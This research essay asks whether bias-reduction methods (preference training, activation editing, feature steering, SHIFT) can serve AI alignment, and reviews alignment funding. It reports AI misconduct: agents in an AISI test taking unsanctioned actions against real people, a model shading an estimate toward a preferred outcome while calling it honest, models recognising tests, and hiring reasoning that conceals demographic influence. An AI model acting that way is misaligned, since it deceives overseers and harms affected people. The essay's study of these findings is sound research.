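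Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows in theory that equal error rates and equal positive predictive value can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the classifier.

A longer list of measures wouldn't guarantee fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some further test. That further test might be trivial, though, and mathematics can't determine whether it matters.

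They also proved a general version of the trade-off for concept erasure. When base rates differ between groups, hiding group membership completely, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps predict the outcome. Removing only part of the group information can preserve some predictive value.

A company that promises to remove bias from a hiring screen has promised very little until it names the measure of bias, the groups and the largest gap it will accept. It should also tell the client which other measures will get worse. The client would learn little from stories like those in the EquitAI demonstration, since none of these measures applies to fictional people.

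In hiring, fairness measures can conflict even when everyone involved wants to be fair. CoinRun has no such conflict, since an agent that gets the coin gives up nothing its designers wanted. Alignment does involve conflicts between people, as when an employer and older applicants want different things from an assistant.

### When groups should get different answers

Treating everyone alike can be a mistake. A doctor who ignored pregnancy when choosing a drug could do serious harm. faAIr allows for legitimate differences, such as different names for girls and boys. But a model that answers almost any question needs far more exceptions than anyone can list.

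In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) build on this difficulty to argue more broadly that no general-purpose language model can be fair, even by a single measure, in the rigorous sense that researchers developed for narrow tasks such as lending.

Anthis and colleagues begin with attempts to hide protected attributes from a model. A lender can delete the "gender" column from a table, but ordinary text contains many clues to such attributes, and language models can guess people's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Deleting the clues damages the text. They give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, a reader can't work out that Alice probably went to Brazil.

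Even if deletion worked, different tasks require different information. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but someone using it to write an email about a conflict at work may need it to account for gender dynamics. Information about a patient's sex or pregnancy can be essential in medicine. If a developer removed every trait that matters for fairness in some task, the model would be of little use for any task. Removing a trait only for lending would require leaving it intact everywhere else, and Anthis and colleagues, who call the result "fairness whack-a-mole", say that current methods aren't precise enough to do this.

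The people affected also vary. A court system can test a reoffending score on defendants in its own area, but a chatbot has no defined population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no useful model can be fair across all the populations people might use it on. Combining two fair models also doesn't guarantee a fair system. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images even for historical settings in which almost all the soldiers and politicians were men of European descent. Outsiders struggled to work out how the text request led to the images.

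Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problem. They go too far when they write that the conflicting measures can't be satisfied at the same time in real settings "even to an approximation", because Bell and colleagues had already found real datasets in which the measures could be approximately satisfied together.

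The argument is strongest against permanent edits. If a developer erases gender from a model's representations to make its lending decisions fairer, the erasure also affects its medical advice. The argument is weaker against a model that can tell a loan application from a medical question and apply a different standard to each. Anthis and colleagues accept that models may eventually do this when instructed to.

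Someone would still have to choose the standards. Some fairness tests concern facts and others concern values. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) classifies the benchmark BBQ as fact-based, Discrim-Eval as value-based, and Difference-Awareness as a mixture. A developer can look up the facts but has to take a position on the values. In Aligned AI's experiment, a person also had to choose, but only between an image of an agent's intended goal and an image of the wrong one, and nobody disputed which was which.

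### Is fairness a property of an algorithm?

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, now doubts that researchers should look for fairness in the algorithm at all. He argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. In his view, fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges.

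Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Readers could still object to jailing people for crimes they haven't committed. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same candidate much higher scores when testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Such a tool could pass a bias audit if it predicted job performance equally badly for men and women.

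Narayanan's stronger example comes from research on bail in Kentucky. When the state introduced risk scores, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Testing only the algorithm would not have revealed this, and a method for training models could not have corrected how the judges responded.

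In 2016, journalists looked at where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in those areas. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Researchers could write a definition of fairness to support almost any view of what Amazon owed the excluded neighbourhoods, but Narayanan concludes that the public should settle that question through democratic politics.

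"Category error" is too strong for some of Narayanan's own examples. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening program after finding it was biased against one gender, and the fault was in the program. Narayanan counts this among the few cases where fixing or withdrawing a discriminatory algorithm was an adequate response. He also accepts fairness measures as warning signs of a problem in the wider system. His examples show only that a fair algorithm isn't enough for a fair decision. The essay is also about decision-making systems, so it applies less to how chatbots write about nurses.

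LaCroix similarly argues that alignment depends on institutions as well as engineering. But people can often find a wrongly learned goal in the agent itself. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin no matter who uses it, whereas the inequality in Kentucky appeared only when judges acted on the scores.

### Goals that nobody thought to look for

Auditors of a hiring screen usually know which kinds of bias to check for first. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 names race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and a tester can change a name or a pronoun in an application and compare the results. Nobody has a similar list of the wrong goals that a highly capable AI system might acquire.

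In July 2026, during a routine cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the incident doesn't show much about ordinary use, and it doesn't establish that the agents had a hidden goal. But AISI discovered the behaviour from the data transfers rather than from a test designed to find it.

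People may also be unable to judge a system's output. Someone reviewing a large program written by an AI may not be able to tell whether it does only what it should, whereas anyone can see that a model chose only one of two equally qualified candidates for an interview.

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question can sometimes help reveal bias even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and in the other if it was below. Most models shifted their answers at least somewhat in the direction that favoured the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a figure below 40 million for the good cause to receive the donation. It started with an estimate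 of 54 million and ended at 36 million, repeatedly describing its figures as honest in its reasoning.

The design is much like changing the name on a job application, so a method from bias research can detect what Betley and colleagues consider a form of misalignment. This supports measuring both problems the same way, but it isn't evidence that the same fix would work for both. The researchers also knew what to vary because, as they note, their tasks contain an easily identified feature that should make no difference to the answer. They suspect that models' values also affect answers where no such feature exists.

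Testing becomes less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges in its alignment research. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when AISI asked two Claude models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and the earlier Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

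Some of the difference could come from how AISI asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt that works well for one model can do little better than chance on another. It is also unclear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which remarking on being tested made a model refuse more requests, and another in which such remarks had little effect on several models.

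Defenders of the shared-method claim can reply that bias is sometimes hidden and unexpected too. Few auditors would have thought to test for the effect of a bookshelf. Betley and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic hiring tests without mentioning this preference in their reasoning. If a language model can recognise a safety test, it may also recognise a bias audit. An ordinary hiring classifier can do neither, so this difficulty depends more on the kind of model than on whether the problem is bias or a wrong goal.

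The reply is less convincing about goals that nobody anticipated. Auditors can compare results across groups without knowing which cue is responsible. If the bookshelf led to fewer interviews for women, auditors could see the gap in the interview figures even if they never suspected it. Someone looking for an unknown goal in a capable AI system doesn't know which figures to compare.

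## Do alignment methods reduce demographic bias, or only hide it?

Alignment methods often reduce the demographic bias in a model's answers, but the underlying associations usually remain and can affect its answers again when the task or wording changes. Researchers call bias in the answers "expressed bias" and associations in the model's internal activations "encoded bias". For example, a model expresses gender bias if it nearly always continues "My friend is a nurse" with "she", and encodes gender bias if its activations for that sentence resemble those for "woman", whatever it writes next.

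Encoded bias isn't always a fault. If a model had no association between nurses and women, a user could not learn from it that most American nurses are women. The association does harm when it affects answers it shouldn't, and a company can miss that harm if it tests only a few kinds of answers.

Developers can try to reduce a model's demographic bias by giving it instructions, training it on examples of better answers, or editing its activations while it runs. In the experiments so far, the best editing methods have lost less of their effect than training or instructions when researchers changed the prompt.

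### Early evidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to be fair. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Anthropic researchers found that telling models not to be biased strongly reduced their bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. This ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and improved with model size and more preference training. The researchers thought that such models were better at following instructions and had learned more about what people consider harmful. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputed the size threshold.

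Questions in this kind of test are short, and the stereotype is easy to spot. In one prompt from *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024), a secretary asks a visitor to sign in, and the model must choose a pronoun for the person who gets the guest badge. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid gender stereotyping and then a request to review the answer, which is more guidance than most real requests contain.

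For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning anyone's race. The models associated the African American dialect with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Preference training had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed this prejudice against the dialect.

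*Aligned but Blind* (2025) offers one explanation for this kind of hidden racial bias. The researchers tested models with the words "black" and "white", which can refer to race or colour, and concluded that alignment made models less aware of race and so increased their implicit bias. A model that doesn't recognise that a sentence is about race may not apply what it learned about avoiding racism. Hofmann and colleagues used a different test, so this finding doesn't confirm their result about dialect.

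### A preference dataset for gender bias

Developers can also make bias the subject of preference training. In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared a dataset built for this purpose with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public 2022 dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant. They had found that 293 of the 3,154 preferred answers (about 9%) in HH-RLHF's samples on gender bias were biased.

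Their own dataset has about 8,000 dialogues, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. GPT-3.5 turned sexist remarks and passages from books about gender into questions and wrote the preferred answers. A weaker model, a version of Llama 2 with no preference training, wrote the rejected ones. Human checkers judged 99.7% of the preferred answers free of gender bias but found bias in only 50.4% of the rejected answers.

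In about half the pairs, then, neither answer was biased, and the preferred one was of higher quality. Zhang and colleagues considered this acceptable because preference training needs only a clear difference in quality. But a model trained on these pairs could learn to write like GPT-3.5 as well as to avoid sexism, and evaluators might reward it for both.

They trained Llama 2 models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

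−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model before DPO. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference, by more than it raises the rejected answer's.

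The researchers compared models with no preference training, models trained on the 45,000 examples in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and models trained on GenderAlign. People ranked the three models' answers to each question by how biased they were, with 3 points for the least biased and 1 for the most:

| Llama 2 size | Preference data | Average points from people | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias score |
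|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 1.58 | 27.9% | 3.0 |
| 7 billion | HH-RLHF | 1.91 | 33.1% | 1.9 |
| 7 billion | GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7% | 0.4 |
| 13 billion | None | 1.64 | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| 13 billion | HH-RLHF | 2.01 | 40.4% | 5.5 |
| 13 billion | GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2% | 2.8 |

People clearly preferred the GenderAlign models, but the 836 questions used in the comparison came from the GenderAlign dataset. Although these questions were kept out of training, they were much closer to GenderAlign's training examples than to HH-RLHF's.

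BBQ is a more independent test, but these models could barely answer its questions. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 33% and a bias score near 0. A model with a bias score of 0.4 was right only 30.7% of the time, so it could have been answering almost at random. The researchers reported a second bias score for ambiguous questions, but in every row it equals the first score multiplied by the share of wrong answers, to within rounding, so it adds no independent evidence.

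In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues credit the larger GenderAlign model with better accuracy than the HH-RLHF one, but their figures show that the HH-RLHF model was more accurate. Training on HH-RLHF raised the larger model's bias score from 4.1 to 5.5. On Winogender, a test of pronouns and occupations, it also raised the average strength of the correlation between the model's pronouns and the real gender make-up of occupations from 0.592 to 0.686, while GenderAlign lowered it to 0.546. With the smaller model, HH-RLHF did slightly better than GenderAlign on that measure.

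Specialised data probably helped, since it also gave better results when the researchers cut both datasets to 1,000 examples with the same mix of biases. In that comparison, human raters gave the smaller model 2.22 points when it was trained on GenderAlign and 1.30 when it was trained on HH-RLHF. The results also suggest that general training for harmlessness can leave gender bias unchanged or make it slightly worse.

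### The starting model

The effect of DPO also depends on the model it starts from. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) compared how 16 models wrote about transgender and nonbinary people with how they wrote about men and women. It measured regard, or how favourably a text portrays someone.

When DPO started directly from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, the gap in negative regard narrowed for three of four models. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning first, which trains a model to imitate example answers. With that step before DPO, the gap widened for three of the four. In some cases, a base model's neutral or positive portrayal of a transgender or nonbinary person became a tragic story.

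One possible reason is that DPO's formula rewards changes relative to the reference model. If fine-tuning has made that model more biased and the preference pairs don't address the bias, DPO is unlikely to remove it. A customer who learns only that a developer used DPO can't tell whether the model became more or less biased.

### What remains after training

Researchers can measure expressed and encoded bias with the same prompts. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three open models sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and "A person I met is an electrician". They collected 60 continuations for each of 14 occupations, and another language model labelled the person in each one female, male or neutral. For an occupation e, with n_F female, n_M male and n_N neutral continuations, the expressed bias was

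bias(e) = (n_F − n_M) / (n_F + n_M + n_N)

For example, 54 male and 6 neutral continuations would give −0.90. The researchers then combined the occupations into a polarisation score. If μ is the average bias across occupations, the score is

polarisation = average of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

If nurses score 0.9 and electricians −0.9, μ is 0 and the polarisation is 0.9. If both score −0.9, the polarisation is 0. The score measures whether a model associates different jobs with different genders, so it would not detect a model that made everyone a man.

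To measure encoded bias, Bouchouchi and colleagues used pairs such as "man" and "woman" to find a gender direction among the activations. For each occupation they calculated how far the activations lay along it:

s(e) = average of ⟨h, v⟩ over the prompts for e

Here h is the list of activations at the end of a prompt, v is the gender direction, and ⟨h, v⟩ multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. A positive score means the model associates the occupation with women.

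They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on more than 12,000 examples from GenderAlign, BBQ and three other bias datasets, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about preference training. The models had already gone through their developers' instruction training, which evidently left plenty of bias. Llama 3.1 8B's score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17 after the fine-tuning, and its scores for nurses and other stereotyped occupations also moved closer to neutral.

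Encoded bias fell too, so the title's "Not Encoded" is a little too strong. But this bias remained above the level the researchers found along random directions, and the order of the occupations changed little. The occupations that the fine-tuned model still associated most with women were generally those for which the original model had most often written "she".

The researchers next asked the fine-tuned models to describe each person as people typically would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time. The stereotypes returned, about as strong as they were originally or stronger. This shows the models still had the associations, but it is weak evidence of harmful bias, because a user who asks for 1950s attitudes should probably get them.

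Tests with ordinary requests gave stronger evidence, but the results depended on the task. When the researchers asked Llama for reading exercises for English learners, fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. When they asked for bedtime stories about a nurse or an electrician, fine-tuning did not reduce it. Aligned AI included a bedtime story in its demonstration of EquitAI, its tool for reducing gender bias. A buyer who wanted such stories would need test results for that task.

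Refusals can hide bias as well. A chatbot that declines to say which of two groups is more trustworthy may still favour one. In *Silenced Biases*, researchers edited models' activations so that the models refused less often, and found unfair preferences that safety training had concealed. A test that counts every refusal as a fair answer would miss these preferences.

Developers can't assume that training a chat model keeps its internal stereotypes out of its answers. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared BERT, an older language model, with the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on seven kinds of stereotype about women. The correlation between the stereotypes a model encoded internally and those it expressed was highest in the chat version, at 0.55.

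Encoded and expressed bias can even point in opposite directions. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports on models that answer questions about images. When the models had to choose a gender for a worker whose picture didn't show it, some or most of them called florists, nurses and preschool teachers men, although their activations associated these jobs with women. The researchers found no job that a model associated internally with men but described as a woman's. Base models already had this pattern, and alignment strengthened it. An audit that looked only for the female-nurse stereotype might have counted these answers as progress.

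### Biases in the other direction

Models can also acquire new asymmetries. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked OpenAI's models to guess who had written 20 phrases with masculine stereotypes and 20 with feminine ones. The models attributed masculine phrases to women much more often than feminine phrases to men. For example, ChatGPT consistently guessed that a girl or woman had written a misspelled message about playing football with a cousin called Michael.

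In another experiment, GPT-4 rated it more acceptable to abuse a man than a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It showed no such difference for torture, which is less central to debates about gender equality. The bias also did not appear when the researchers directly asked GPT-4 to rank moral violations.

Fulgu and Capraro suggest that the result for the phrases reflects how society has tried harder to bring women into traditionally male roles than men into traditionally female ones. Models could have learned this from ordinary text, from preference training or from both. The experiments used finished models, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The same limitation applies to Gao and colleagues' finding that newer models often favoured Black-sounding names in hiring.

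### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

An employer could try to prevent such gaps by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using real résumés from IT workers. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and added one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to detailed principles for fair hiring.

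In short prompts, the instructions kept the difference between interview rates for Black and White candidates below 2 percentage points in all four open models the researchers tested. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

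Wherever the bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description mentioned wanting people from all backgrounds, but the bias was about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases, which might have encouraged it.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. A recruiter reading these explanations would have seen no sign of the bias.

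The researchers then edited the activations of the open models, which they could access directly. They used a technique called affine concept editing, often shortened to ACE, though it is not the same as Aligned AI's ACE algorithm. They ran the models on artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending, and calculated the average activations for each demographic group. The difference between two groups' averages, after scaling, gave a direction u for race or gender. The neutral point was halfway between the groups:

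b = ½ ( ⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩ )

Here r₊ and r₋ are the two groups' average activations. While a model read a résumé, the researchers moved its activations v to the neutral point:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The sum covers the race and gender directions, and the edit applied to every token in every layer. Suppose the average position along the gender direction is 13 for men's résumés and 9 for women's. The edit moves every résumé to 11, the midpoint, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish men from women. Setting every résumé to 0 would also remove the difference, but 0 is far from anything the model normally encounters, and this simpler method badly damaged the two Gemma 3 models.

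Editing usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. When the résumés listed membership of a college's alumni group instead of a name, the models favoured graduates of Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Editing greatly reduced this preference too, although the researchers had derived the race direction from entirely different texts.

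The edit slightly lowered most of the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, and 1.11 and 3.71 for the two Gemma 3 models. MMLU isn't designed to test tasks in which a person's sex matters, such as choosing a drug during pregnancy, so an employer could use this edit for hiring with more confidence than a hospital could use it for treatment.

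Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and two genders, without detailed job descriptions. They also did not measure whether the chosen candidates would do the job well. Within those limits, their study is the strongest evidence that an editing method can reduce bias in a realistic task where instructions fail.

### Steering Claude's features

Other forms of editing have done less well. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up earlier demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet. In one of them, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge. A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers can associate with a recognisable topic. To steer the model, they add a fixed amount α of the feature's direction v to its activations h:

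h′ = h + αv

Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and politics. With steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Beyond that range, its accuracy dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

Strengthening the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ by 10% and age bias by 13%. The researchers had labelled the feature by the texts that activated it, and such labels don't reliably predict how a feature will affect the answers. Raising a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy.

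The side effects extended beyond demographic bias. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. In a small comparison on these political topics, ordinary instructions gave about as much control as steering and had similar side effects.

The formulas show one reason steering may be less reliable than the hiring edit. If two résumés are at 13 and 9 along a gender direction, steering by 5 moves them to 18 and 14, still 4 apart. The hiring edit removes the difference by moving both to 11. Steering can still change the bias, because later layers may respond to it in complicated ways, but it doesn't directly stop the model from distinguishing the two groups.

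Anthropic used only multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers to each, and did not test hiring decisions or stories. Its researchers concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

### A gender classifier as practice for oversight

Editing can also help researchers find out which rule a model has learned. *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced a method called SHIFT to help people oversee models whose behaviour alone reveals too little. For example, a chatbot that has learned to win its overseers' approval might give the same answers as one that behaves well. The overseers then couldn't tell the two apart by rating their answers, and would have to look at how each model produces them.

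The classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses was a small version of this problem for which the researchers knew the right answers. They held back biographies of female professors and male nurses to check their work. Overseers of real chatbots might not have such answers.

SHIFT begins by breaking down the activations x of a language model into features:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

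Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how active it is, b is a constant and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a large amount of text, and uses only a few of them for any one input, which makes them easier to interpret. The researchers then estimate how much each feature affects the classifier by comparing its performance, m, with and without the feature:

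effect of feature i = m(with fᵢ set to 0) − m(with fᵢ unchanged)

A person looks at texts that strongly activate the most influential features. If a feature responds to "she" and "her", the person can judge that it has nothing to do with being a nurse and switch it off. Switching off such features raised accuracy in the worst group from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 89.0%.

Individual neurons were much less useful, because almost none had a recognisable meaning. When the researchers used the answers from the balanced biographies to choose 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy in the worst group reached only 41.5%.

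The researchers also argued that a cue is a problem if it is unintended, even when it predicts well. This makes SHIFT relevant to demographic cues that remain accurate, such as sex in a hiring decision.

### Was the practice problem too easy?

The online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* showed that a much simpler method could match these results. The method deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trains a new classifier on the remaining text. This classifier was 93.7% accurate on balanced biographies and 89.2% accurate in the worst group. However, it used an earlier layer of the language model than the SHIFT experiment had, and with the same layer, overall accuracy was only 86.5%.

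In other tests, switching off just ten features from the model's first stage, before it has combined words into phrases, gave 72.3% accuracy in the worst group, while switching off only the later features gave 58.5%. These results also indicate that much of SHIFT's success on this task came from removing gendered words, though some came from switching off features deeper in the model.

The post concluded that the biographies were a poor test, but did not claim that SHIFT was a bad method. A reply agreed that the simple alternative of deleting words mattered, because SHIFT might also fail wherever that fails. It added that SHIFT has the advantage of being able to reveal a misleading cue nobody has noticed, while someone deleting words has to know which ones to delete.

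Researchers still use the task to compare interpretability tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used it to test autoencoders designed for rare concepts, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* used it in 2026. So a bias dataset has become a standard test for tools that might later help with alignment in the narrow sense.

Methods have also moved from safety research to bias research. The hiring edit by Karvonen and Marks came from work on why chatbots refuse requests, and Samuel Marks was also the first author of the SHIFT paper. Bouchouchi and colleagues took a technique for removing refusals and used it to remove gender. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) presents steering directions for eight kinds of social bias, each created using 300 examples. The two fields therefore do exchange methods, though the tests so far have mostly been on bias.

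### Training and editing on the same model

Most of these experiments used different models and tasks, so their figures don't show directly whether training or editing works better. Bouchouchi and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Besides fine-tuning Llama, they removed its gender direction while it ran, with and without the prompt about the 1950s. Polarisation across occupations was:

| Version of Llama | Gender direction left in | Gender direction removed |
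|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned model, 1950s prompt | 0.39 | 0.11 |

On ordinary prompts, removing the direction worked about as well as fine-tuning. It also kept most of the stereotypes from returning with the 1950s prompt, and it reduced bias in the original model's bedtime stories, where fine-tuning had failed. The experiment shows that the model was using the encoded associations to produce its stereotypes.

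But removing the direction left the model's weights unchanged, so the associations it had learned would return if someone ran it without the edit. The edited activations were bound to contain no gender information by this measure, because the researchers removed the same direction they used to measure it. The model could still hold related information in other directions.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer doesn't have to intervene every time the model runs. In principle, it also lets the model learn when gender is relevant. A developer could combine the methods by training for general behaviour and adding an edit for tasks such as hiring, where gender should have no effect. These experiments suggest the edit would be a useful safeguard, provided the developer also tested it on realistic prompts.

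### What this means for narrow alignment

In the hiring experiment, the models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender influenced their decisions, but editing the directions that represent race and gender in the models' activations changed those decisions. Activations can therefore reveal an influence that a model's explanations leave out. People overseeing more capable systems could look for a hidden motive in the same way, if they knew what to look for and the model represented it in a similarly simple form.

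The method used to find a gender direction may not work for an aim that researchers haven't identified. They can find a gender direction because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are easy to collect, but they have no equally reliable pairs for an unknown aim. The aim also may not fit a single direction. Bouchouchi and colleagues caution that race, age and disability may not each fit one, and a plan to deceive an overseer could be more complicated still.

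A method's success at reducing bias is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a highly capable system with the wrong goal. Because bias is the easier problem, failing to reduce it is stronger evidence that the method won't work. Karvonen and Marks argue similarly that less familiar biases may be even more likely to survive, since a few sentences about a company's culture were enough to bring back discrimination by race and gender, which developers have worked hard to prevent. The same reasoning should make developers cautious about a model that behaves well in a safety test.

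A better test of the shared-method claim would use a model with a known fault unrelated to demographic groups. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* suggests trying SHIFT on reward models that confuse flattery with correctness, or on models that researchers have trained to behave differently after deployment. Researchers could check whether SHIFT finds the fault without advance knowledge of it, and whether it works better than a simpler method such as deleting words.

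## Does the alignment label bring money and research attention?

There is little sign that researchers gain money or attention by calling work on demographic bias "alignment". Alignment funders tend to describe their aims in ways that mostly exclude such work, fairness research has had funding under its own name, and academic authors rarely describe racial harm as a safety problem. But this evidence comes mostly from funders' calls for proposals and counts of papers, which can't isolate the effect of the label.

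### What would show an effect?

The best evidence would be funders treating similar work differently depending on what it is called. An experimenter could write a proposal for reducing gender bias in hiring screens, call it "fairness" work in half the copies and "alignment" work in the other half, and ask grant reviewers to score it. Gao and colleagues used much the same design when they gave language models pairs of equally qualified candidates with different names.

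An experiment with real grant decisions would have to be very large. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government, accepted about 7.5% of its applications. Suppose a better label would raise that to 10%. If p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them, a common rule of thumb for the number of proposals needed under each name is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

An 80% chance of detecting the difference would therefore require about 2,000 proposals under each name. Asking reviewers for scores would be more practical, because a score carries more information than a yes-or-no answer.

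Researchers could also compare the change in funding for teams that renamed their work with the change for similar teams that kept the old name. Without the second group, they might mistake a general rise in funding for an effect of the label. Even with it, the teams that chose a new name might have gained more because they were better at writing applications.

The two large publication studies discussed below don't show whether the alignment label brings in money, because they count papers and co-authors instead of grants. Aligned AI's funding round doesn't show this either, because nothing connects the investors' money to the company's bias tools.

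### What alignment funders pay for

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). New partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI describes the £27 million as available in one place and as awarded in another, *The Alignment Project*. If it awarded the whole sum, the average grant was about £450,000.

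The fund's scope is narrower than AISI's definition of alignment, which is developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". That definition could easily include a hiring screen that rejects women against the employer's wishes. In *Our priority research areas*, however, AISI asks projects either to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them, or to design systems that don't attempt such actions. A biased hiring screen can seriously harm applicants, but few people would call it a threat to collective security.

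When applicants asked about other borderline subjects, AISI answered in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that work on data privacy or software security was in scope if it had a link to AI safety and security risks. It also welcomed non-technical projects and was open to innovative topics outside its list. By the same reasoning, a bias project with a link to those risks could probably have applied.

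To get alignment money for bias work, an applicant would have needed to persuade reviewers of some version of the shared-method claim, not just give the project a new title. A team that wanted to improve SHIFT, the method for finding and switching off a classifier's gender features, could have honestly argued that working on gender was practice for finding hidden aims. But it would have been hard to explain what balancing the pronouns a chatbot uses for nurses had to do with collective security.

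Public descriptions of seven of the 60 awards don't mention demographic bias:

| Lead researchers or organisation | Subject |
|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be easier to inspect and less inclined to act on its own |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economic rules and incentives for controlling advanced AI |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | More predictable training |
| Linglong Kong | Correcting misaligned behaviour that emerges over time |
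| Bei Jiang | Estimating the frequency of very rare failures |
| Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous system |
| John Duchi | The data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences |

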